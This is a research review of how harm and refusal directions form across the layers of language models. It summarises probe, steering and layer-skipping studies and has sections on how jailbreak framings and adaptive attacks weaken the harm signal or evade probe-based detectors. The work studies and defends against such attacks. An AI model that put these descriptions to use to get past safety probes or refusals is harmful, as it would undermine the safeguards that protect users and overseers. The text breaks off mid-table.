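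Comparisons involving the lowest layers call for more caution. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tests how much the directions for six moral concepts, including care versus harm, change when the examples are resampled. In layers 0 to 2 of the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B, all six fell below the study's stability threshold of 0.8. Nearly all were above it from layer 6 upwards. A low cosine between layers 1 and 10 might therefore mean only that the direction at layer 1 was hard to estimate.

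Directions can turn without any loss of information. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors at layer $\ell$. Because each layer adds to the residual stream,

$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the difference between what layer $\ell$ adds to harmful prompts and what it adds to harmless ones. If $\Delta_\ell$ points the same way as $\delta_{\ell-1}$, the signal grows and its direction stays the same. If it is at right angles, the direction turns, but the old difference is still there. Only if it points partly backwards does the old difference shrink. A probe refitted at each layer follows $\delta_\ell$ wherever it goes, so it can score well throughout.

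### Why a low cosine need not mean failed transfer

From their low cosines, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros concluded that a self-harm direction from an early layer does not transfer to late layers, but they did not test one there. The earlier formula shows why the test is necessary. Suppose the classes at the late layer are 6 standard deviations apart, and the early direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the line between their centres. Along the early direction the centres are still $6 \times 0.3 = 1.8$ apart, so

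$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.8}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.90$$

The two directions are 73° apart, yet the old probe ranks 90% of pairs correctly. The table shows the same calculation for other values. As before, the last column is calculated with a new threshold at the test layer.

| Cosine | AUROC, $d = 2$ | AUROC, $d = 4$ | AUROC, $d = 6$ | TPR at 1% FPR, $d = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
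| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

A separation of 6 would give a probe trained at that layer an AUROC of about 0.99999, which is plausible only on easy prompts. Llorente-Saguer's tuned harm directions had an average AUROC of 0.982, equivalent to a separation of about 3. At that separation, a cosine of 0.3 gives an AUROC of 0.74. For self-harm in Llama-3.2-3B, the separation was about 2.1 on the easier dataset and the average cosine between early and late layers was 0.27, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. An early probe would probably still beat chance on the late layers there, but it would be of little practical use.

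The formula assumes that the classes are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction. Real activations badly violate this assumption because a few components of the residual stream have very large values, which can also dominate a cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared two related models at the same layer. In one model family, the cosine between their unscaled harm directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were used. Even after rescaling, the formula predicted that transferred probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%.

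The sign of the cosine also matters, but Kocielnik and colleagues and *Geometric Evolution Maps* both report absolute values, so a complete reversal of direction would look the same as no change. With a separation of 6, a cosine of 0.3 gives an AUROC of 0.90, while a cosine of −0.3 gives 0.10. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the probe itself or reporting the cosine with its sign.

### The missing matrix for harmful intent

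As of December 2026, no published study appears to report a full cross-layer matrix for harmful intent with matched wording and cluster tests. Zacharopoulos and colleagues combined all three, but for Greek word order. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports something close to one row of such a matrix. It compares a refusal direction from one layer of a Gemma and a Llama model with the activations at earlier layers. Harmful prompts were already closer to this direction than harmless ones in those layers, and their similarity to it grew up to the layer it came from. This suggests that part of the direction exists early, but the comparison concerns refusal rather than harmful intent and does not cover later layers.

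Matched wording is the hardest part. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. Training on XSTest itself would help, but in "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", the word "person" still gives the answer away. Sets of four questions can remove this cue. Each begins "How do I", followed by one of two verbs and one of two endings:

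| | start | stop |
|---|---|---|
| a fire in a stranger's house | Harmful | Harmless |
| a stranger's heart | Harmless | Harmful |

Every word and every pair of adjacent words occurs equally often in the harmful and the harmless questions, so a classifier that counts them can do no better than chance. To separate the classes, the model has to combine the verb with what follows it.

The experiment could then run as follows.

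1. Write about 1,600 sets of four, keep only those whose labels several people agree on, and divide them by topic into 16 equal blocks.
2. Put each question in the model's chat template and record the vector of the last token, which is the same for every question, at every layer.
3. Pair the blocks. In each pair, fit a mean-difference probe at every layer on one block, then test it at every layer on the other. This gives eight matrices that share no prompts.
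4. Record the AUROC in each cell and, wherever the test layer's own probe beats chance, the share of its separation that the transferred probe keeps.
5. Apply a cluster-based permutation test to the eight matrices. Flipping their signs gives $2^8 = 256$ combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. A second test should compare each cell with the test layer's own probe, because transfer can beat chance and still lose most of the signal.
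6. Repeat everything on a copy of the model with random weights, where scores should stay at chance, and on several model families.

With 1,600 sets, each probe would train on about 200 harmful and 200 harmless questions, well above the 50 per class at which Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference probes levelled off. Each layer would also have eight directions fitted to different questions, and the cosines between them would show how much of an apparent change in direction between layers is only estimation error.

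Separate blocks matter because the choice of prompts can change the result. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which group of XSTest prompts was left out. Even these controls would leave one cue, which is how often people write a given combination of words. Researchers could check for it by testing whether the probability the model assigns to each question predicts its label.

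Each account of how harmful intent develops with depth predicts a different result.

| What happens to harmful intent | AUROC matrix | Share of separation kept |
|---|---|---|
| The model never combines the words into a harmful meaning | Chance everywhere | Not defined |
| One direction forms and then lasts | A square block from the onset layer upwards | Close to 100% throughout the block |
| The direction turns steadily | A narrow band along the diagonal | Falls towards zero with distance |
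| Later layers add new components and keep the old ones | Wide transfer, better from early to late layers than the reverse | Below 100%, but similar in both directions |
| The representation changes form before the output | Two blocks with little or reversed transfer between them | Near zero or negative between the blocks |

The existing evidence fits the fourth account best. In Kirch and colleagues' matrices, probes transferred better to deeper layers than to earlier ones, and the self-harm directions kept more of their early component than they would have if they had turned steadily. But neither study used labels for harmful intent, and the smooth decline in transfer across the matrices suggests that later layers don't preserve the early components perfectly.

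## Recognising harm and refusing it depend on different layers

A harm direction may persist through every layer without affecting the reply, so researchers have to change what layers do to find out which ones the reply depends on. In *SafeDepth*, Nizhang Li and Ian Harris studied models that skip some of their layers.

### Models that skip layers

Running every token through every layer takes a lot of compute, so some developers add a router, a small network that decides for each token whether to run a layer or skip it. Li and Harris tested two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, with routers added. FlexiDepth can skip any layer from 17 to 32, while DiffSkip skips only the MLP part of a layer.

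The original model gave harmful answers to 8.33% of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 41.67% for FlexiDepth and 31.25% for DiffSkip. These figures fit a set of 96 prompts, with 8, 40 and 30 harmful answers. Both layer-skipping versions also wrongly refused 12% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 4.4% for the original, so skipping layers didn't simply make the model more willing to answer. DiffSkip's result is harder to interpret because 92% of its WildJailbreak answers got stuck in repetition.

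FlexiDepth always runs its first 16 layers, so skipping layers can't change a probe's result on the prompt at layer 16. Whatever made the answers more harmful must have started in the upper half of the model.

### Running the skipped layers again

Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth run all its layers in one phase (reading the prompt or writing the answer) or in both.

| When all layers ran | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
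|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| While answering | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Restoring the layers while the model read the prompt removed most of the harmful answers, but it also more than doubled the wrong refusals. Some of the gain may come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. This can't be the whole explanation, because restoring the layers during both reading and answering reduced both harmful answers and wrong refusals. Li and Harris don't explain why wrong refusals were so common when the layers were restored only during reading.

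The model also selects the first word of its reply during the reading phase, and refusals often begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Restoring the layers could therefore have improved the model's representation of the request, its selection of the first word, or both.

Li and Harris also restored one layer at a time. Before any layer was restored, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 50.0% of the prompts in this test, which differs from the earlier figure probably because the prompt set was different. Running layer 18 or layer 20 while the model processed the prompt lowered the rate to 21.9%. Layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and layer 32 made no difference. The rate also stayed at 50.0% when layer 18 ran only while the model generated its answer. The location of a layer therefore mattered more than the number of layers run. Small differences between layers mean little, however, because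 the percentages are consistent with a set of only 32 prompts, in which layer 23 would have changed a single answer in the total.

### Readable at layer 16, unsettled at layer 20

Li and Harris next trained a linear probe for harm at every layer, using the last token of the prompt. On held-out prompts, AUROC reached 0.946 at layer 16. In the same study, however, 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger score at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer.

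We don't know how many of the other 138 prompts also had a positive score, so the count doesn't show whether the score predicted refusal. The count also depends on the probe's threshold, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. The 62 cases are best understood as disagreements between the probe and the model's behaviour.

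Li and Harris changed whether the model ran or skipped a single layer while reading the prompt, to see whether later layers could change the outcome. One prompt, which asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, scored strongly positive on the layer 16 probe. The model refused when it ran layer 21 and wrote the report when it skipped that layer. Another prompt asked for an exposé based on unverified online claims. The model refused when it ran layer 20 and complied when it skipped that layer.

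Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a missing layer did the opposite for one. The model still refused in another 170 combinations. Li and Harris cite these 170 cases as evidence that the intervention is selective, but these cases also suggest that few refusals depend on any single layer.

In a further test, Li and Harris used a harmless prompt that asked for a tutorial on finding and repairing flaws in login systems, and a harmful one that asked how to exploit them. They replaced the harmless prompt's last-token vector at layer 16 with the harmful prompt's. The model then began by saying that it could not provide tutorials, but went on to outline how to repair the flaws. A random vector of the same length did not produce this opening. Later layers therefore used something in the layer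 16 vector that affects refusal. However, the test covered only one pair of prompts, and it replaced the entire vector, not just the part that a harm probe reads.

### Training a router for safety

Li and Harris used these findings to train a router of their own, also called SafeDepth. It can skip any of the 32 layers, and small adapter networks approximate the output of the skipped ones. The first stage of training reduces computation while keeping predictions close to the original model's. The second stage finds harmful requests that the model answers, changes some of the run-or-skip decisions, and generates the answer again. The router then learns to prefer the changes that led to safe answers. The original model's weights stay fixed.

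| Model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench jailbreaks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 8.33% | 9.00% | 4.40% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 55.44% | 12.00% |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 25.25% | 4.00% |

SafeDepth eliminated the extra wrong refusals on XSTest but only about a third of the extra harmful answers on WildJailbreak. It scored 58.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 67.0% for the original model and 65.5% for FlexiDepth. On WildJailbreak it used about a quarter less computation than FlexiDepth, but more than the original model, whose replies were half as long.

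### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Li and Harris looked across layers for the difference between recognising harm and refusing it. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, had found a similar difference between two token positions, the end of the user's request and the end of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers deleted the template tokens that follow the request, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

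Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the vectors of these exceptions with those of refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the exceptions were closer to the group that matched them in harmfulness, but at the last token of the prompt they were closer to the group that the model had treated the same way.

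The researchers took a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was about 0.1 (an angle of 84°). Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse it, so this test couldn't distinguish the directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this task, recognising harm should lead to an affirmative answer instead of a refusal.

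| Request in the question | Normal answer | After changing the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harm direction made the model refuse in ordinary conversation but answer "Certainly" in this task, so the direction doesn't simply make negative words more likely. Both effects make sense if it changes the model's representation of how harmful the request is. Adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No" even for the bomb request, where "No" meant that the request was harmless.

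The cake example reveals little about the refusal direction, because the model would have answered "No" anyway. The bomb example is more informative, but answering "No" is different from declining to answer. In a discussion of their results, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may make refusal words more likely without representing a decision to decline. The test is therefore good evidence that the two directions have different functions, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents.

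Reading a direction at the last token of the request also has a weakness, because requests end in different tokens. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last explained how prompts scored along the harm direction. After the researchers corrected for this, scores from models trained on the same data recipe still had an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes, so the direction probably contains other information. The problem could affect Zhao and colleagues' comparison of groups, but it is less likely to affect the "Certainly" test, which measures how a direction changes the answer.

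### The two directions across depth

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the angle between the harm and refusal directions at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32. They diverged in layers 20 to 28 and were nearly at right angles at layer 27. Chua and colleagues argue that at these later layers, a prompt can produce a strong harm signal with little refusal signal, or the reverse. These layers are close to those where Li and Harris could change a reply, although the two studies used different versions of Llama.

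This pattern doesn't hold in Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the 28 layers, without a clear peak in the middle. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen, since a later comparison lists it among the models whose two directions overlap most.

A second difficulty is that Chua and colleagues fitted both directions to the same harmful and harmless prompts, changing only the token they read. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, where harm and refusal almost coincide, so their names for the directions rely on Zhao and colleagues' results. Harm directions can also differ greatly between reading positions, so some of the angle between the two directions may have nothing to do with refusal.

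### Training both signals to appear together

HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, a training method meant to close the gap between the two directions. At a chosen layer, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the vector of the request's last token and the harm direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the vector of the prompt's last token and the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, training reduces the loss

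$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. If a jailbreak prompt has a harm cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of either cosine.

A similar loss applies to the average vector of the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to its original answers. Chua and colleagues applied the method at layers where the harm and refusal directions were well separated but each still resembled its counterpart in the reply. These were layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen.

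The word "coupling" is slightly misleading because the two terms of the loss are independent. Training encourages both signals to be high on the same prompts but doesn't directly teach the model to refuse whenever it detects harm. Even so, the two directions became more alike in the trained layers and the layers above them.

Chua and colleagues had a language model grade the replies to four kinds of jailbreak from 1 to 5, then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this score an attack success rate, but it measures how harmful the replies were on average, not the share of attacks that succeeded. HARC reduced the score from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen, with almost no change in average performance on general tests. After HARC, the most effective of the four was CodeAttack, which presents a harmful request as a programming task. Its score in Llama fell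 only from 0.350 to 0.290.

Chua and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested the reduced versions on three of the four attacks. The table gives the scores for Llama.

| Training | Harmfulness score | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% |
| Refusal examples, with harmless answers kept close to the original | 0.233 | 6.5% |
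| The same, plus the loss on prompt tokens | 0.120 | 3.9% |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 3.5% |

About 70% of the reduction in harmfulness came from training that didn't use the harm and refusal directions. In Qwen, the figure was about 50%. The directions seem to help, because adding them reduced both harmful answers and wrong refusals. But Chua and colleagues didn't test the loss at other layers, so their results don't show that the late layers are the best place for it.

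### Readable depth and decisive depth

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured where harm in spoken requests is readable and where it affects refusal in the same model. They used 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on a related subject. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers. At each of several layers, they fitted a mean-difference direction, measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests, and then removed it at that layer alone.

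To measure the effect, they compared the model's scores for words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", with its scores for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure":

$$G = \log\sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$ as the first token of the reply, and $R$ and $C$ are the sets of refusal and compliant openings. $G$ is the log odds of a refusal opening over a compliant one, so a change of −2.3 in $G$ divides the odds by about 10.

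| Layer | Average change in $G$ | Factor by which the odds fall |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| 14 | −2.51 | 12 |
| 16 | −7.10 | 1,200 |
| 17 | −9.19 | 9,800 |
| 20 | −5.43 | 230 |

AUROC was already at least 0.997 at layer 8, but removing the direction there had only about one-seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. The harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones were ordinary commands, which probably exaggerated both results. When Foo and Lee refitted the directions with XSTest's safe prompts, the effect shrank to −1.79 at layer 16 and −0.03 at layer 8, so the large difference between the layers remained.

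The small effect of removing the direction at layer 8 doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information there, since later layers might rebuild it. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed $G$ by −6.01, which fits this explanation. But removal at layer 15 alone also has a large effect, so the result doesn't establish that later layers rebuild the information.

A change in $G$ also doesn't always change the reply. Removing the direction at an influential layer turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers. In another model, DeSTA2.5, removing it reduced $G$ by nearly as much but produced no harmful answers. This may be partly because DeSTA2.5 started with a higher $G$.

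Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that adding a harm direction restored refusal most often at an earlier layer. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages, with layers numbered 0 to 18. For harmful requests that the model had answered, adding the direction at every generated token restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. In a separate test at layer 10, the harm direction restored refusal in 65% of cases, compared with about 13% for a random direction.

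The different depths in the two studies need not conflict, because the most influential layer depends partly on whether researchers add or remove the direction. If they add it early, many later layers can act on it, but if they remove it early, those layers may rebuild it.

When Sarvam-30B refused, its activations also shifted in a direction nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. The size of this shift grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single forward pass made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the output. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its refusals may depend more on repeated passes than other models' refusals do.

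Some late layers seem to affect the wording of a refusal as well as whether one occurs. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examines a component of refusal linked to dangerous content in Gemma-2-9B. Removing it had almost no effect at layer 9 of 42 and a clear effect at layer 20. At layer 31, removing it also replaced first-person refusals with general warnings, such as a statement that a chemical is highly toxic.

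### Do later layers use what the probe finds?

Another possible explanation for the 62 prompts in *SafeDepth* is that the probe detected topics or phrases that often accompany harm, while the later layers responded to something else. In that case, the later layers had no usable representation of harm to act on. Li and Harris report neither a text-only baseline nor a test on reworded prompts, so their AUROC of 0.946 doesn't rule this out. Probing a deeper layer may not help, because Wang and colleagues' probes failed on unfamiliar prompts at every depth tested.

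Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much of a probe's information a model uses, with a probe for truth rather than harm. They used a network called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to them.

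The two lists shared only 2 of their top 16 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for longer lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing 16 features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe therefore drew on some information that affected the answer and much that had little effect on it.

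Part of the mismatch came from the ranking method, which ignored how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing the probe's 16 main features changed 17.6% of the answers. A probe can therefore find information the model uses even when the probe's largest weights are a poor guide to which features matter.

The evidence also suggests that models use at least part of what harm probes detect. Models refused less often after Mohammad and Bayazıt removed middle-layer harm directions. Zhao and colleagues changed models' behaviour by adding harm directions, as did Kompella and Mahajan. But Li and Harris never removed or added the direction their own probe found, so they didn't show that Llama's later layers use it.

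Both explanations of the 62 prompts are compatible with harm being readable halfway through a model, before its behaviour is settled. Researchers could distinguish them by strengthening the probe's direction at layer 16 until each prompt scores as high as typical refused ones. If the model then refuses, later layers can use that direction, and the original signal was probably too weak. If it still complies, and the same change also has no effect on harmless prompts, the probe is probably detecting something that later layers don't use.

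## What jailbreak prompts do to the signal across depth

The 62 prompts in *SafeDepth* registered as dangerous and still led to harmful answers. Jailbreaks aim to produce such answers, usually by surrounding a harmful request with other text, such as a role-play or a claim that the content is fictional. With this text added, the harm signal might never form, might form and then fade in later layers, or might survive in a direction or at a token that the probe doesn't read.

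To test how jailbreaks affect the signal across depth, researchers train a probe at each layer on ordinary prompts, freeze it, and apply it to jailbreaks. They can also train a new probe on disguised prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless.

| What happens to the signal | Frozen probe at the last token | New probe trained on disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| It never forms | Misses jailbreaks at every layer | Also fails at every layer |
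| It forms and then fades | Catches them in middle layers, misses them later | Also fails in later layers |
| It changes direction | Misses them wherever the direction has changed | Works |
| It stays at other tokens | Misses them | Fails at the last token, works at others |

If a frozen probe fails at every layer, the signal may be missing or may have changed form. Training a new probe can show which, but only if the harmless requests have the same jailbreak disguise as the harmful ones. Otherwise, the new probe can succeed by detecting the disguise instead of the harmful intent.

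### A peak at layer 66 of 80

Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reported signs of a fading signal in a forum post about Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. Hoffend wrote 300 sets of three prompts, 60 of them in a jailbreak category. A typical set has a harmless base request (how to make a loud bang for a theatre production), a harmful variant (how to make a device that shatters windows in a crowded area) and a paraphrase of the base. The index at layer $\ell$ is

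$$S_\ell = D_\ell(\text{base}, \text{variant}) - D_\ell(\text{base}, \text{paraphrase})$$

where $D_\ell$ is the cosine distance, or one minus the cosine, between the two prompts' vectors. If the variant is 0.40 from the base and the paraphrase is 0.05 from it, the index is 0.35. The subtraction is meant to remove the change that any rewording would cause. Hoffend read the vectors at a single space inserted after the prompt.

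For ordinary harmful requests, the index grew from about 0.002 at the first layer to about 0.35 at the last. It peaked at layers 75 to 77 and lost only 6% to 13% of its peak value before the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

Hoffend suggests that late layers may override a harm signal that the middle layers contain, but warns that the unusual formatting of jailbreaks could also explain the fall. The sample jailbreak set in the post makes the second explanation more likely. Its base prompt asks how to break into a car, its variant puts the same question behind a fake system instruction, and its paraphrase asks how to get into a car without keys. The index therefore measures the effect of the fake instruction rather than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A fall means the late layers represent the question with and without the fake instruction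 more similarly, which could happen if the instruction had little effect on the answer.

The loss is also only partial. Hoffend found that in 286 of the 300 sets, the average index was clearly higher in layers above 50 than in layers up to 20, so this must hold for at least 46 of the 60 jailbreak sets. The study covers one model and includes no harmless requests in jailbreak formatting, which Hoffend names as the most important missing control.

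### Why smaller models show a steady rise

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that the harm projection of jailbreaks rose steadily through the layers in its models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Model size could explain the conflict with Hoffend's result, but no one has applied both measures to the same model.

Evidence from another measure suggests that model size is not the main reason. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At eight layers in each, it converted every token's vector into a next-word prediction, calculated how uncertain that prediction was, and measured how consistently the uncertainty rose or fell over the prompt. This trend separated harmful from harmless prompts best at intermediate layers and less well at the last one, so a late decline can appear in small models too. It can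 also appear without jailbreaks, since the harmful prompts were mostly plain requests from AdvBench and two similar collections.

The differences between the two measures are a better explanation. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a new harm direction at each layer, using data that included jailbreak-style prompts, so their projection could keep rising even if the signal changed direction. Hoffend's index isn't tied to a direction and counts every difference between two prompts, including formatting.

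A simple example shows how both results could be true of one model. For vectors of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to squared distance, and the squares of perpendicular differences add up. Suppose that at layer 66, formatting contributes 9 units to the squared distance between a jailbreak and a harmless prompt, and harm contributes 1. At the last layer, formatting contributes 3 and harm contributes 2. The total falls 50%, from 10 to 5, while harm's contribution doubles.

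### Where probes fail under attack

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, mapped probe scores across layers for 16 kinds of added text. The maps cover six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The study's seventh model, with 72 billion parameters, appears only in measurements of compute use.

Small neural networks, each trained on the last token's vector at one layer, detected all the unmodified harmful prompts at high rates. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, adding text before the request, such as a statement that the content was fictional or artistic, left detection high in early layers but reduced it sharply in deeper ones. Adding text after the request mainly reduced detection in the middle layers. No layer reliably detected every kind of modified prompt.

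Role-play framings reduced the models' refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks often leave the harm signal intact in the middle layers and override it later. In Qwen2.5-7B, they also compared the vectors for each original prompt and its modified version. With role-play, the cosine between the two was about 0.7 to 0.8 through the early and middle layers and dropped below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. This late drop may be a consequence of the switch from refusing to complying, not its cause, because the last layers have to produce a different first word for an answer than for a refusal.

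The probes' training data weakens the claim that they detect harmful intent. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 sentences about happy home life. In Qwen3-4B, the probes already separated the two well at the first layer, most likely by vocabulary. Adding a statement that the content is fictional doesn't remove the explicit words, so an early probe can still detect them.

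The position of the added text matters too. Only text added after the request changes which token comes last. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine distance between original and modified prompts was 0.47 for text added at the end and 0.09 for the same kind of text at the start. Some of this difference probably comes from reading a different token, though Liu and colleagues interpret the larger figure as a sign of a more disruptive attack.

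*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) provides direct evidence that an early probe can detect topics instead of harm. A probe at layer 8 separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.866, but it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. A probe at layer 16 detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.933, and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. Neither probe blocked any of 300 prompts that an attacker had adapted to the defences. At layer 16, even the highest-scoring of these prompts fell well below the blocking threshold.

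An optimised attack does not always suppress the signal all the way to the output. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), prompts from an attack aimed at layer 18 scored near zero along the refusal direction at that layer but moved back towards the harmful side by layer 32. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which the signal fades in late layers, so the depth at which it weakens depends partly on what the attack targets.

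In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), skipping the layers that a classifier had linked to jailbreaks stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention part of these layers stopped 61. The layers therefore contributed to the harmful answers, but the count of stopped jailbreaks includes disrupted output as well as refusals, so the model may sometimes have become unable to answer coherently instead of refusing.

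### What combining layers recovers

Liu and colleagues built a detector called Sentinel to compensate for the weaknesses of individual layers. It starts with layers whose probes perform well and drops those that respond to the different kinds of added text in nearly the same way. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from the remaining layers' vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sentinel uses layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 of 32.

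On I2P, a collection of prompts for image generators, Sentinel detected 76% of the harmful prompts using Qwen2.5-7B's activations. The model itself identified only 13% when asked to rate their safety. On a set of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, Sentinel was 91% accurate, compared with 72% for the best of three other detectors that use a model's internal activity.

Results were much weaker on a mixed dataset of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. Sentinel's accuracy was about 84% in every model, but about 84% of the examples were harmful, so flagging every example would score about the same. With Qwen3-4B, it caught 99.96% of the harmful examples but also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught between 5% and 26% of the harmful examples, depending on the model.

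Using several layers makes the detector harder to evade, even for an attacker who knows its weights and searches for text that lowers its score. This attack defeated a single-layer version every time, after 13 steps on average, but succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full Sentinel. Changes that lowered the score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones. Still, a success rate as high as 58% is difficult to reconcile with the paper's claim that detection accuracy stays above 94% under adaptive attack.

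### The size of the drop and the success of the attack

If jailbreaks work by weakening the harm signal, those that weaken it most should succeed most often. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) examined this in Vicuna 13B, a chat model that is easy to jailbreak, using 24 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They computed a mean-difference harm direction at layer 20 of 40 from the harmful requests and a harmless version of each, which ChatGPT had written with most of the same words. Vocabulary was therefore less of a confound than in many probe studies.

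At the last token of the instruction, plain harmful requests had an average cosine of 0.55 with the harm direction. Most of the successful kinds of jailbreak had a much lower cosine. But two kinds that altered the spelling had a negative cosine and succeeded less than 20% of the time, partly because the model didn't always understand the request. Asking for an encyclopedia article was also an exception, succeeding 67% of the time even though the harm signal remained fairly strong.

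An expanded version of the study, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), covers seven models and 26 kinds of jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks again lowered the cosine in most models, but larger drops did not clearly correspond to higher success rates. Poetry requests caused one of the largest drops, yet only 33% of them succeeded in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5-14B, one kind of evil-persona prompt caused a smaller drop and succeeded 96% of the time. In MPT-7B the signal fell much less, although several kinds of jailbreak succeeded more than three-quarters of the time.

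This comparison is less decisive than it seems because the researchers measured the drop only on successful jailbreaks. They compared different kinds of jailbreak but did not compare successes with failures of the same kind. Within each kind, the prompts with the largest drops could still be the most likely to succeed.

A jailbreak can lower the cosine without weakening the harm signal by adding unrelated components, which lengthen the vector but leave the harm component unchanged.

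Ball and colleagues also tested the signal's role by changing the models' activations. For each kind of jailbreak, they averaged the change it caused in the activations to get a jailbreak vector. They then subtracted this vector at a middle layer while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked, including those of other kinds. They repeated the test after removing the harm direction from the jailbreak vector. The table shows how many of these jailbreaks still worked in five of the models.

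| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harm direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
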